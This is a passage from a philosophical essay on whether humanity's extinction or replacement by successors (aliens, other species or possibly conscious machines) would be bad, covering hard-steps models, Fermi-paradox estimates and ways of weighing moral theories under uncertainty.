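With *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. If there are six, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. On planets that do succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however hard each one is. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) finds that Earth's history roughly fits this pattern. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*, and the average gap between them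 is 0.84 billion years. Heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide will probably kill at least the land plants in another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun burns out.

If a pandemic killed only humans, there would still be plants, complex cells and animals, so evolution would have to repeat only the last step, from animals to intelligent life. Suppose a billion years remain and the step is equally likely to happen at any time. If it takes 100 billion years on average, the chance that it happens again is about 1%. At 10 billion years the chance is about 10%, at 1 billion it is 63%, and at 100 million it is practically certain. Carter's argument suggests that some steps are hard, but it doesn't show whether this is one of them or how hard it is. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks. Surviving animals would already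 have the genetic code but would have to develop symbolic language.

Mills and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, conditions on Earth held evolution back. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere didn't stay above that level until about 400 million years ago. So humans couldn't have lived here for the first 91% of the planet's history, however quickly evolution worked.

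They also doubt that an event was improbable just because we know of only one case, since others may have left no trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know of them. The first case may also prevent later ones. Humans may have driven the Neanderthals and other close relatives to extinction by taking over their way of life. If our presence stops another technological species from evolving, our disappearance would remove that obstacle.

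Mills and colleagues add that crows use tools and that octopuses, though only very distantly related to us, are highly intelligent. This makes a second technological species more plausible, but animals have had breathable air for 400 million years, and as far as we know only one lineage has developed advanced technology. Mills and colleagues point out that we might not recognise the remains of an industrial civilisation from the distant past. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their account predicts that oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on older Earth-like planets, so telescope observations may help to decide the matter.

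### Civilisations from other planets

The Drake equation is the usual way to estimate how many civilisations our galaxy contains. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that have planets, life, intelligence and detectable technology, and by how long such civilisations last. People often enter a single best guess for each factor and get a large number, which makes it puzzling that we have found no other civilisations.

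Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes from using a single guess for each uncertain factor. In their example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy would be almost impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low values can make the product tiny.

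The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They get a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Our failure to find other civilizations raises these figures to 53–99.6% and 39–85%. The low ends come from detecting no signals from nearby stars, and the high ends from the fact that no other civilization has settled our part of the galaxy.

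The exact percentages depend on ranges that the three chose. The general result depends less on those choices, since they still get 41% and 32% when they give every factor except the origin of life its most optimistic published value. But we can't subtract these figures from 100% to get *r*. The equation counts civilisations that we could detect now. Some of those might never travel, and civilisations it leaves out might arise in a billion years. Still, if life hardly ever begins, we shouldn't expect anyone from beyond Earth to take our place.

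Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reach a very different conclusion by asking why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If intelligence needs several hard steps, planets with more time are far more likely to produce it, so most civilisations should arise long after ours. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

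"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" suggests that other civilisations limit how late one like ours can evolve. "Grabby" civilisations spread in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and disappear only if another grabby civilisation displaces them. Once they have filled the universe, no civilisation can evolve in unoccupied space as ours did, so any that does must do so earlier.

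Hanson and colleagues' model has only three parameters. They use the number of hard steps in Earth's history to estimate how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises over time. They estimate how common grabby civilisations are by assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. They estimate how fast these civilisations expand from the fact that we don't see any. Slow expanders would cover large patches of our sky, but fast ones follow closely behind their light, so few observers see them before they arrive.

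By their estimates, grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If that is right, others will eventually take nearly everything we leave, and *r* is close to 1, less whatever is wasted in the meantime.

This model is hard to reconcile with a high chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues don't take into account how early we are, while Hanson and colleagues think our earliness needs explaining. It may not need explaining if planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly unfit for life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes intelligence must evolve much as it did here, and that many planets are ocean worlds, to which the usual objections to habitability hardly apply. Their reply makes the puzzle harder to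 dismiss, but nobody knows whether ocean worlds produce civilisations.

The model also relies on hard steps, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that criticism by Mills and colleagues has reduced its impact. But rejecting hard steps doesn't make a replacement less likely, because if evolution reaches intelligence fairly reliably, another intelligent species could well arise on Earth. Civilisations should then also be common on old Earth-like planets, and we would need another explanation for why we haven't noticed them. Perhaps we haven't looked hard enough, or they rarely expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines could also spread through space without using enough energy for us to detect.

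*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates, as a best guess, that if humanity never spread into space, others would take at least 84% of the resources we could have used. Its more cautious figure is 64%. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of us, who will choose whatever we choose, and both figures depend on the contested idea that we should count the results of their choices along with our own. Worlds with many civilisations then matter more, because up to a point they contain more copies of us. Someone who counts only what her own action causes should expect most of these resources to go unclaimed.

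### Whether they would do better or worse than us

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think a civilisation that replaced ours would probably be worse, judged by the values we would hold after ideal reflection. Those values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share them than the descendants of octopuses are. They expect other civilisations to be indifferent to what we care about rather than opposed to it, but indifference can cause a lot of harm, as it does on factory farms.

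This has a surprising consequence for people who expect the human future to be bad. Suppose an optimist thinks the human future would contain 3 units of good and 1 of bad, and a pessimist thinks it would contain 1 of good and 3 of bad. Both think a replacement would contain 4 units in total, with half the ratio of good to bad that they expect for the human future, and both put *r* at 0.3.

| | Human future | Replacement | Extinction (0.3 × replacement) | Loss from extinction |
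|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Pessimist | −2 | −2.86 | −0.86 | −1.14 |

If nobody could replace us, the loss from extinction would be 2 for the optimist and −2 for the pessimist, and someone who gave both opinions equal weight would be indifferent. With a possible replacement, extinction is slightly less bad for the optimist and much less good for the pessimist. Someone who gives both opinions equal weight then expects a loss of 0.31 and should want humanity to survive.

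But the result follows from assuming that others would do worse. If their ratio of good to bad were twice ours instead of half, the person in between would expect a gain of 0.31 from extinction. If the ratios were equal, she would be indifferent again.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that several early readers didn't expect the values they would hold after reflection to depend on being human. They also mention that humans may be unusually bad at cooperating, compared with intelligent ants, for instance. They expect other species to do worse because human descendants are more likely to share our values, but any other species could make the same argument about its own descendants. Reflective octopuses could conclude that our survival would be the worse outcome. The argument gives humans a good reason to favour the human future, much as Williams thought we could, but it wouldn't persuade an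 outsider.

Others argue that we should not expect human and alien civilisations to differ in value. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* calls favouring humans over advanced aliens "planetism" and compares it to favouring one's own species over cows and shrimp. It argues that we know far too little to expect humans to produce much more or less value than average. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that we can hardly predict what any civilisation will do in the far future, so we should assume that human and alien civilisations are worth about the same until we find that humans are very unusual.

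If that is right, V(replacement) equals V(human future), and extinction would destroy a fraction 1 − *r* of the value. That is 70% if *r* is 0.3 and 16% if *r* is 0.84. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* concludes that preventing extinction matters much less for the far future than people suppose, though it might matter just as much to those alive now.

The argument shows that we can't assume we are better, but it is less clear that "average" means anything here. In the discussion of *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, one participant concedes that we can compare a family's genes or a scientist's research with the average because we can measure other people's, but that we have no such measure for alien life yet. We also don't know which civilisations to average over. Only those that survive and spread could replace us. They might be more cooperative than most, since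 they avoided destroying themselves, or greedier, since greed may be why they spread. Humans could therefore be average among all civilisations and still be much better or worse than the ones likely to replace us.

We do know something about how humans and their possible successors might differ. Someone who cares only about the balance of pleasure over pain may have little reason to favour humans, but someone who also values friendship, humour and music knows that humans have them and can only guess whether aliens would. A species descended from chimpanzees would probably be more likely than aliens to have them, because it would inherit a long childhood, play and strong attachments.

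The argument also concerns what to expect if nobody intervenes. People can still try to make the human future kinder, for example by treating animals better, but they can do little about how aliens treat theirs. Even if humanity starts out average, keeping it alive therefore preserves a future that people can improve.

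## Weighing the theories by expected moral value

Someone may doubt the total view without being sure it is false. One proposal is that she should treat this doubt like any other, and consider both how likely each theory is to be true and how much would be at stake if it were.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this kind of reasoning with a doctor called Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug would relieve it without curing it. One of two other drugs would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, the first drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has an expected value of 0. Jill should therefore choose the first drug, although she knows one of the others would be better.

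Expected moral value extends this reasoning from facts to theories. We multiply a world's value on each theory by our credence in that theory, and add up the results:

EMV(*w*) = *p*₁ × *V*₁(*w*) + *p*₂ × *V*₂(*w*) + … + *p*ₙ × *V*ₙ(*w*)

Here *p*₁ is our credence in the first theory, *V*₁(*w*) is the value of world *w* if that theory is true, and so on for every theory we take seriously.

One might object that a moral theory such as the total view is presumably necessarily true if it is true, so its probability can only be 1 or 0. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply in *Moral Uncertainty* that the same goes for mathematics. The thousandth digit of π either is a 7 or isn't, yet someone who hasn't worked it out could sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

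### Theories with different units

A more serious problem is that two theories may measure value in different units. Greaves and Ord illustrate it with two small populations.

| World | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

A is better on the average view, but B is better on the total view. For someone with a credence of ½ in each view, the expected moral value of B minus that of A seems to be ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5, so B is better.

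But nothing in the average view determines the size of its unit. We could multiply all its values by a million, so that A is worth 50 million and B 25 million. It would still be the same theory, just as a mountain is no higher when we measure it in millimetres. But B's expected value would now be about 12.5 million lower than A's. A comes out ahead whenever we multiply the average view's values by more than 8.

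We might try to find the right factor by looking at cases where the two views differ only in their units. Among the four people in A, giving everyone one more unit of welfare adds 1 to the average and 4 to the total, which suggests multiplying the average view's values by 4. B then wins by 50. But it is also natural to apply the same reasoning to the sixteen people in B, which suggests multiplying by 16, and then A wins by 100.

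Not multiplying at all gives strange results when populations are large. MacAskill and colleagues quote Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If one unit of average welfare counts the same as one unit of total welfare, we should adopt the policy unless we are more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view.

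MacAskill and colleagues think it goes too far to conclude, as some philosophers do, that we can never, or hardly ever, compare amounts of value across theories, because people make such comparisons all the time. For example, it makes sense to say that killing animals is much more wrong if they have the same rights as humans than if they don't. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* similarly argues that we can make precise comparisons between theories that share enough principles, even if we can't compare very different ones.

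The total view and the view that only existing people count agree that it is good to improve the life of someone alive now. We can therefore assume that one more unit of welfare for that person is worth the same on both views, and this fixes all the other comparisons between them. For example, giving ten future people one more unit each is worth ten times as much on the total view and nothing on the other. This is the most convincing answer to the problem of units, but it works only for theories that overlap. It offers no obvious way to compare a utilitarian's reasons with those of a Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong however much good they do.

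### Why the total view prevails in large populations

Greaves and Ord found that in some choices the size of the unit matters less as populations grow. Suppose one person with a lifetime welfare of 10 joins a population whose average is 50.

On the total view, this adds 10 to the value of the world, however many people there already are. On the average view, it makes the world worse, but by an amount that shrinks as the population grows. The average falls by 10 if there were 3 people before and by 0.04 if there were 999. On a variable-value view, the loss also shrinks towards zero as the population grows. If only existing people count, the addition makes no difference.

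Suppose someone has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and multiplies the average view's values by a million. The addition still has positive expected moral value once the population exceeds about 400 million. A lower credence in the total view or a larger factor would raise the required population. But as long as that credence is above zero, the total view determines whether the expected value is positive once the population is large enough.

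Hurka wanted extra people to matter less as the population grows. But for someone who divides her credence between the total and average views, the total view has more influence in a large population than in a small one.

The result also holds when the choice affects whether a large future population will exist. In one of Greaves and Ord's cases, people now alive can have slightly better lives by accepting a small risk of extinction. In another, they can make a sacrifice to settle other planets. On the total view, the stakes grow in proportion to the number of future people. If only existing people count, the stakes are limited to the benefit or sacrifice to people now alive. The stakes are also limited on the average view, because average welfare can't be higher than the highest individual level or lower than the lowest. As the future population grows, the total view's stakes therefore come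 to exceed any fixed multiple of those on the other two views.

Greaves and Ord derive this result for theories that give every world a definite value and compare every pair of worlds. That excludes Rabinowicz's range of critical levels and Parfit's imprecise comparisons. They also assume that the factor for converting one theory's units into another's doesn't change with population size, which Mogensen considers a bigger concession than it looks. Some methods of setting the scale violate this assumption. Even if it holds, the total view may not outweigh a theory whose opposing stakes also grow without limit.

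### Several critical levels act as one

Critical-level views have stakes that grow in this way, because each additional life changes the value of the world by a fixed amount. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of α, and a unit of welfare is worth the same on both. A new life with a welfare of *w* then contributes

0.4 × *w* + 0.1 × (*w* − α) = 0.5 × (*w* − α/5)

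to expected moral value. This is exactly what it would contribute if she had 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5. However many critical-level views she considers possible, together they act as one view whose level is the average of theirs, weighted by her credences. The total view is simply the member of this family with a level of zero. It is therefore this combined view, and not necessarily the total view itself, that prevails in large populations.

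If α is 10, the combined level is 2, so each life at 1 in the crowded future counts as −1. That future is the best of the four on the total view, but here it becomes by far the worst. Even someone who divided her credence between only the total view and a critical level of 10 would need just over 2% in the latter to rank the crowded future below the successor future. As with any critical level, though, a large enough crowd with lives just above the combined level would still beat the successor future.

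Mogensen points out that no plausible view of this kind has a negative critical level, so uncertainty can only raise the combined level above zero. He finds this disturbing, because there is a good case that the most plausible positive level lies above the welfare of most lives. If someone's combined level were higher than the welfare of future humans, the argument from large populations would favour extinction.

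### What the extinction calculation measures

To test whether real populations are large enough for the total view to prevail, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, each living for a hundred years. That makes 70 trillion future people. They also suppose that the present generation can reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare.

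If seven billion people make this sacrifice, they lose as much welfare as seven million whole lives contain. A 1-in-100,000 chance of securing 70 trillion lives has an expected value of 700 million lives. The expected net gain is therefore 693 million lives on the total view, but if only existing people count, there is a loss of seven million. Since the gain is 99 times the loss, someone divided between these views should favour the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the other.

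Greaves and Ord think a million years is, if anything, a cautious estimate, since our species is already about 200,000 years old and the average mammal species lasts one to two million years. But the answer depends heavily on this estimate. If humanity could expect only another 100,000 years, the ratio would be 9 to 1. At 10,000 years, the gain would equal the sacrifice, and the total view would give no reason to make the sacrifice.

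Their calculation for settling space gives a much more extreme result. They suppose that people reduce their quality of life by 10% for a hundred years in order to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population, with lives half as good. The ratio is then 100 million to 1. With only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each, it would still be about 49 to 1.

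Neither calculation requires the future people to be human. The extinction case also assumes that nobody would follow us. If other civilisations would eventually take 84% of what we left and use it equally well, preventing extinction would preserve only 16% of the value, or 112 million lives instead of 700 million. The ratio would fall from 99:1 to 15:1. If successors at a welfare level of 80 were certain to replace the same number of humans at 50, then under the total view extinction would be an improvement, and the present generation would have no reason to make sacrifices to prevent it.

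The argument from large populations is therefore a reason to want a future with very many good lives. It supports human survival only if our survival is the best way to get such a future.

### Choosing between humans and successors

In the four-futures example, replacing 100 billion future humans with better-off successors raises total welfare by 2,992 billion units, even though the eight billion people now alive lose one unit each. If only existing people count, replacement is worse by eight billion units. For someone with a credence of *p* in the total view and the rest in counting only existing people, the successor future is better if

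*p* × 2,992 > (1 − *p*) × 8

This is true once *p* exceeds 8/3,000, or about 0.27%. The table gives the expected moral value of each future at three credences, in billions of units.

| Future | 0.1% credence in the total view | 1% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 405 | 450 | 2,900 |
| Successor | 400 | 472 | 4,392 |
| Crowded | 402 | 492 | 5,392 |
| Empty | 392 | 392 | 392 |

The crowded future does better than the successor future in every column. Existing people fare equally well in both, so even a tiny credence in the total view is enough to favor the crowded future, unless she also has some credence in a critical-level view.

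The 0.27% threshold depends on how much people now alive would lose. If each of them lost ten units instead of one, the threshold would be about 2.7%. If their lifetime welfare fell from 50 to zero, it would still be about 13%. Many people who are quite sure that the total view is false wouldn't put its probability below 13%, so expected moral value could favour replacement even if people now alive lost everything good in their lives. That wouldn't give anyone the right to impose replacement on them, but doubting the total view does very little to protect them.

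### Doubt about whether successors have welfare

These figures assume that the successors would have a welfare of 80. Suppose instead that they have this welfare with probability *q*, and otherwise feel nothing and have no welfare. On the total view, the expected value of the successor future is then 392 + 8,000*q*, compared with 5,400 for the human future. Replacement is better only if *q* exceeds 5,008/8,000, or about 63%.

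The required probability is so high because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Replacing humans gains 2,992 units if the successors have welfare but loses 5,008 if they have none, since the result is then no better than an empty future.

| Credence in the total view | How probable it must be that successors have welfare |
|---|---|
| 0.27% | practically certain |
| 1% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 63.5% |
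| 50% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 62.6% |

Raising one's credence in the total view from 10% to 100% hardly changes the required probability that the successors are conscious. So someone who thinks there is an even chance that they are conscious should prefer the human future, however confident she is in the total view. Finding out whether machines can feel would help her more than reading more about population ethics.

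A risk of misery further weakens the case for replacement. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the successors live at 80, a 20% chance that they feel nothing and a 10% chance that they live at −80. The expected value of their future is then 5,192, which is less than that of the human future, even though the chance of good lives is above 63%.

Even a probability of about 1% that the successors have any welfare would be enough to justify replacing us if their welfare would then be 5,000. Doubt about consciousness is therefore enough to reject replacement by moderately better-off successors, but not by the "super-beneficiaries" that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

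It may be hard to tell whether a doubt about successors is factual or moral. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone, Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether this is because she knows too little about what chickens experience or because she is unsure what makes something a person. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding.

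The two kinds of doubt can also combine. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the successors would be conscious, and a 20% chance that, if they weren't, their knowledge and achievements would still make their lives just as good. The overall probability that they have welfare is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, which isn't quite enough.

### Views that favour humans

The total view easily outweighs the view that only existing people count, because so little is at stake on the latter. The total view has a much harder time outweighing a view that counts the welfare of all humans, including those not yet born, but not the welfare of successors. On such a view, replacing humans loses 5,008 billion units. Someone divided between it and the total view should choose the successors only if her credence in the total view is above 63%. This is the same figure as before because successors add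 nothing to the sum whether they have no welfare or have welfare that doesn't count. Increasing the number of lives doesn't help the total view either, since the stakes on both sides grow together.

The calculation can also include humanity's final value. MacAskill and colleagues argue that if we are unsure whether things other than welfare have value, we should give them some weight, because great art or a well-preserved landscape isn't bad in itself on any reasonable view. Suppose someone has 80% credence in the total view and 20% in a view that adds a fixed amount for humanity's survival. That amount would have to be almost 15,000 billion units, nearly three times all the welfare in the human future, before she should prefer that future. A fixed amount also matters less as populations grow. But if a conservative thinks humanity's survival adds value in every generation, the stakes on her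 view grow with the length of the future, so the total view doesn't automatically outweigh it.

A milder partiality gives human welfare extra weight without ignoring successors. It still faces the problem of units, even though the theories have a lot in common. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there can be several reasonable ways to compare the same two theories, and that practical conclusions depend on which we adopt. His later book with Bykvist and Ord gives the example of Harry, who thinks a unit of human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as a unit of an animal's, but suspects that they may matter equally. If they do, either animals matter 10,000 times more than he thought or humans matter 10,000 times less. With the book's illustrative numbers, he should give up chicken if his credence in equality is above about 1% on the first comparison,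 but only if it is above about 99% on the second.

The same ambiguity affects the choice between humans and successors. Suppose someone is unsure whether a unit of human welfare matters three times as much as a unit of successor welfare, as partiality implies, or the same amount, as the total view implies. If partiality triples the value of human lives and leaves the value of successors' lives unchanged, she should choose the human future once her credence in partiality passes about 30%. If partiality instead leaves the value of human lives unchanged and cuts the value of successors' lives to a third, the threshold is about 56%. At a credence of 40%, she should choose the human future on the first comparison and successors on the second.

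## Where expected moral value is disputed and what could replace it

Someone who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion may still give that view a little credence. If she then chooses by expected moral value, she may have to accept that for any world of excellent lives, there is a world of lives barely worth living that she should rank higher, even if she thinks it is probably worse. Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. It can arise because the stakes keep growing with the population on the total view but not on most rival views.

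### A repugnant conclusion for the undecided

Greaves and Ord point out that the conclusion doesn't follow if she also gives some credence to a positive critical level. With the rest of her credence in the total view, just over 2% credence in a critical level of 10 was enough to rank the crowded future below the successor future.

But a large enough population with lives just above her averaged critical level still has more expected moral value than a smaller population with much better lives. If she has 90% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 10, the average is 1, so lives at 1 add nothing. Lives at 1.1 add 0.1 each, and slightly more than 79,000 billion of them would be better than 100 billion successors at 80. Greaves and Ord concede that this weaker conclusion is unlikely to satisfy anyone who disliked the original.

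They also argue that the effective conclusion is easier to believe than the original. On the average view, for example, replacing lives at 80 with lives at 1 lowers value by 79 points, however many lives there are, while on the total view the gain grows without limit as the number of new lives increases. Choosing the larger population could therefore be a sensible bet even if it is probably worse, much as insuring a house is sensible although it probably won't burn down. But a person who follows this reasoning may still create trillions of dull lives while being 99% sure that she is making a mistake.

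Some methods of setting the units in which we compare theories might stop the total view from prevailing in populations of realistic size. Greaves and Ord think this can't remove the effective repugnant conclusion, because repugnant conclusions have always been about populations as large as we like. The exception is a method that rescales the theories afresh for each choice between two options, so that neither theory can ever have more at stake than the other.

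Perhaps we should treat the effective conclusion as a refutation of expected moral value. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence in the goodness of setting cats on fire shouldn't govern anyone's behaviour, whatever the supposed stakes. They compare such cases to "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger promises you any reward you ask for in return for your wallet. If you ask for a large enough reward, handing over the wallet has positive expected value. Yet people insure their homes against disasters that have well under a 1% chance of happening, and nobody thinks them foolish. Greaves and Ord therefore suggest a limited change to expected value theory that affects only tiny probabilities of enormous stakes.

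That change would do little to help an opponent of replacement. Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view or a critical-level view. In the four-futures example, 1% credence in the total view was enough to rank the crowded future first, even with the other 99% in the view that only existing people count. Someone who objects to that result also has to object to using expected moral value in fairly ordinary cases.

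### How much humanity's survival is worth

Calculating expected moral value also requires numbers that some theories don't provide. Suppose someone splits their credence equally between the total view and a view that counts only existing people but adds an unspecified loss, *F*, if humanity ends. Replacement gains 2,992 billion units on the total view and loses 8 billion plus *F* on the other, so it has the higher expected moral value if *F* is below 2,984 billion.

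Neither theory fixes *F*. The total view gives humanity no final value, and one can agree with Frick that humanity has final value without knowing how much welfare it is worth. We can still work out what different values of *F* would imply.

| *F*, in billions of units | Compared with the lifetime welfare of everyone now alive | Credence in the total view above which replacement is better |
|---|---|---|
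| 0 | None | 0.27% |
| 40 | A tenth | 1.6% |
| 400 | All of it | 12% |
| 2,984 | About seven and a half times as much | 50% |
| 30,000 | Seventy-five times as much | 91% |

One could try to estimate *F* by asking what people now alive should give up to keep humanity going. If *F* is above 400 billion, it would be better for them to lose everything good in their lives than for humanity to end. Many people would find that excessive, which suggests a lower figure. But a loss can be terrible even if nobody is obliged to make such a sacrifice to prevent it.

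The required figure looks less extreme if humanity's survival adds value in each generation. The 100 billion future humans would fill about 12.5 generations of eight billion people. Survival would have to be worth about 240 billion units per generation, or 60% of that generation's welfare.

Someone might respond by dividing her credence among several values of *F*. Suppose she is 90% confident that *F* is 100 billion and 10% confident that it is 40,000 billion, within the half of her credence that goes to humanity's final value. The average is 4,090 billion, so she should reject replacement, although she thinks the lower figure far more likely. A small credence in an enormous value can therefore favour humanity as easily as it can favour the crowded future. Greaves and Ord would give very little credence to such "hysterical" versions of a theory, but it is hard to say when a high estimate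 of humanity's value becomes hysterical.

### Giving each theory an equal say

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected value as the basis for decisions under moral uncertainty. It proposes methods that treat the problem like combining the interests of different people in a society. MacAskill and colleagues also borrow from voting, but only for theories with no common unit. They want each such theory to have an "equal say", in proportion to a person's credence in it.

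Ted Lockhart suggested making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much power to theories that sort nearly everything into two classes. Suppose one theory absolutely forbids lying, while the worst outcome on another is ten billion lives of agony. If the gaps are equal, lying to a murderer at the door is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. A one-in-a-hundred-million credence in the first theory would then be enough to forbid the lie.

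Their own method rescales the theories so that they all have the same variance, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread around their average. We then calculate expected values as before.

When there are only two options, every theory that ranks one above the other ends up with the same gap between them, so the choice depends only on credence. A person choosing between the human and successor futures should favour replacement if more than half her credence is in theories that rank the successor future higher. She no longer needs to know *F*. But this is a serious fault, because a theory on which humanity's survival matters slightly has as much influence as one on which it matters more than anything else.

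The method also makes the choice depend on which other options are available. The table below uses all four futures. The second theory counts existing people and humanity's survival, and its scores do not depend on *F*.

| | Human | Successor | Crowded | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | −0.20 | 0.60 | 1.13 | −1.53 |
| Existing people and humanity's survival | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
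| Someone 60% confident in the total view | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −1.15 |

With four futures to choose from, this person should choose the human one. If the crowded and empty futures become impossible, even though she wasn't going to choose either of those two, she should switch to the successor future.

MacAskill and colleagues accept results of this kind, though not with great confidence. They argue that such a rule invites voters in elections to misstate their preferences, which theories can't do, and that the alternative, measuring the variance over all conceivable options, would be very hard to apply. Even so, the problem is awkward for a decision about humanity's future. Nobody has a definitive list of possible futures, so whoever drew one up could change the answer by adding a future that nobody wanted.

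### Acting on the most likely theory

Under a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, you act on the theory in which you have the most credence. If that is the total view, you would favour replacement and rank the crowded future above both the human and successor ones. If it is a view that counts only existing people or values humanity for its own sake, you would keep the human future. The rule needs no common unit and can't lead you to act on a theory you find very improbable when you have a more plausible one.

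Someone who always acts on her favourite moral theory, the one she finds most likely, can end up acting on a theory she thinks is probably false. Greaves and Ord imagine someone who gives her favourite theory only 10% credence. Following the rule could require her to choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another.

MacAskill and colleagues raise the further problem of how to count theories. Suppose someone has 60% credence in the total view, which supports replacement, and 40% in a view that favours humanity. If she follows her favourite theory, she should choose replacement. She then realises that the total view comes in two versions, one that counts only pleasure and one that also counts knowledge. Both support replacement, but if she gives each 30% credence, her favourite theory is now the one that favours humanity, so her choice reverses.

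Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose treating two theories as one if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. But most theories have many slightly different versions, which could disagree on some choice you might face. MacAskill and colleagues describe a person with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, all of which recommend the same act in the case at hand. Under the rule, she should follow utilitarianism.

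She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, no matter how many theories support it. This rule avoids the counting problem, and in a choice between two futures it usually agrees with equalising the variance. But it can't recommend a compromise that is second best on every theory. For example, Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to give humans a small share of resources isn't ideal on the total view and may not be ideal for humans either, but it may still be the most sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which view is true.

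### A parliament of theories

Bostrom and Ord have suggested reaching compromises between moral theories by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and trade votes, so they can give way on matters of little importance to them in return for support on what they care about most.

A parliament like this would probably not choose complete replacement if it could divide the future. Suppose humans filled a tenth of the 100 billion future places, at a welfare of 50, and successors filled the rest at 80. Total welfare would be 8,100 billion units, assuming people now alive were as happy as they would be in the human future. Supporters of the total view would get 90% of what they stood to gain from replacement, and people who mainly wanted humanity to survive would get what they wanted, so both groups would have reason to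 accept.

A possible compromise also matters for expected moral value. For someone who splits her credence equally between the total view and the view with a loss of *F*, this mixed future is better than complete replacement if *F* is above 284 billion. Without the compromise, humanity's survival would have to be worth ten times as much before she should refuse complete replacement.

The main weakness of the parliament is that its decisions depend on rules that the basic idea leaves open, such as what happens if delegates fail to agree, which issues they can trade, and whether a majority can ignore everyone else. Delegates who oppose the default future have to offer concessions to change it, whether that default is a human future or a takeover by successors. If the future can't be divided, a simple majority vote makes the result depend on credence alone.

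### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Weatherson, Harman and Hedden think we ought to follow the true moral theory whatever our credences. On their view, the search for a better rule is misguided, and whether we should make way for successors depends only on which theory is true.

Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* describes someone who is 90% sure that an act is required but that refusing would be only a minor wrong, and 10% sure that the act is deeply wrong. Doing it seems too risky. Harman holds that she should still do it if it is in fact required. If uncertainty could change what we ought to do, Harman argues, then being convinced of a false moral view would excuse terrible behaviour.

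This worry is serious here. If a government convinced itself that human lives had no value and replaced its citizens with machines, its sincerity wouldn't excuse it. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Andrew Sepielli replies to Harman that the relevant probabilities are epistemic, roughly the credences a person ought to have, so a fanatic's unwarranted certainty wouldn't make his conduct right.

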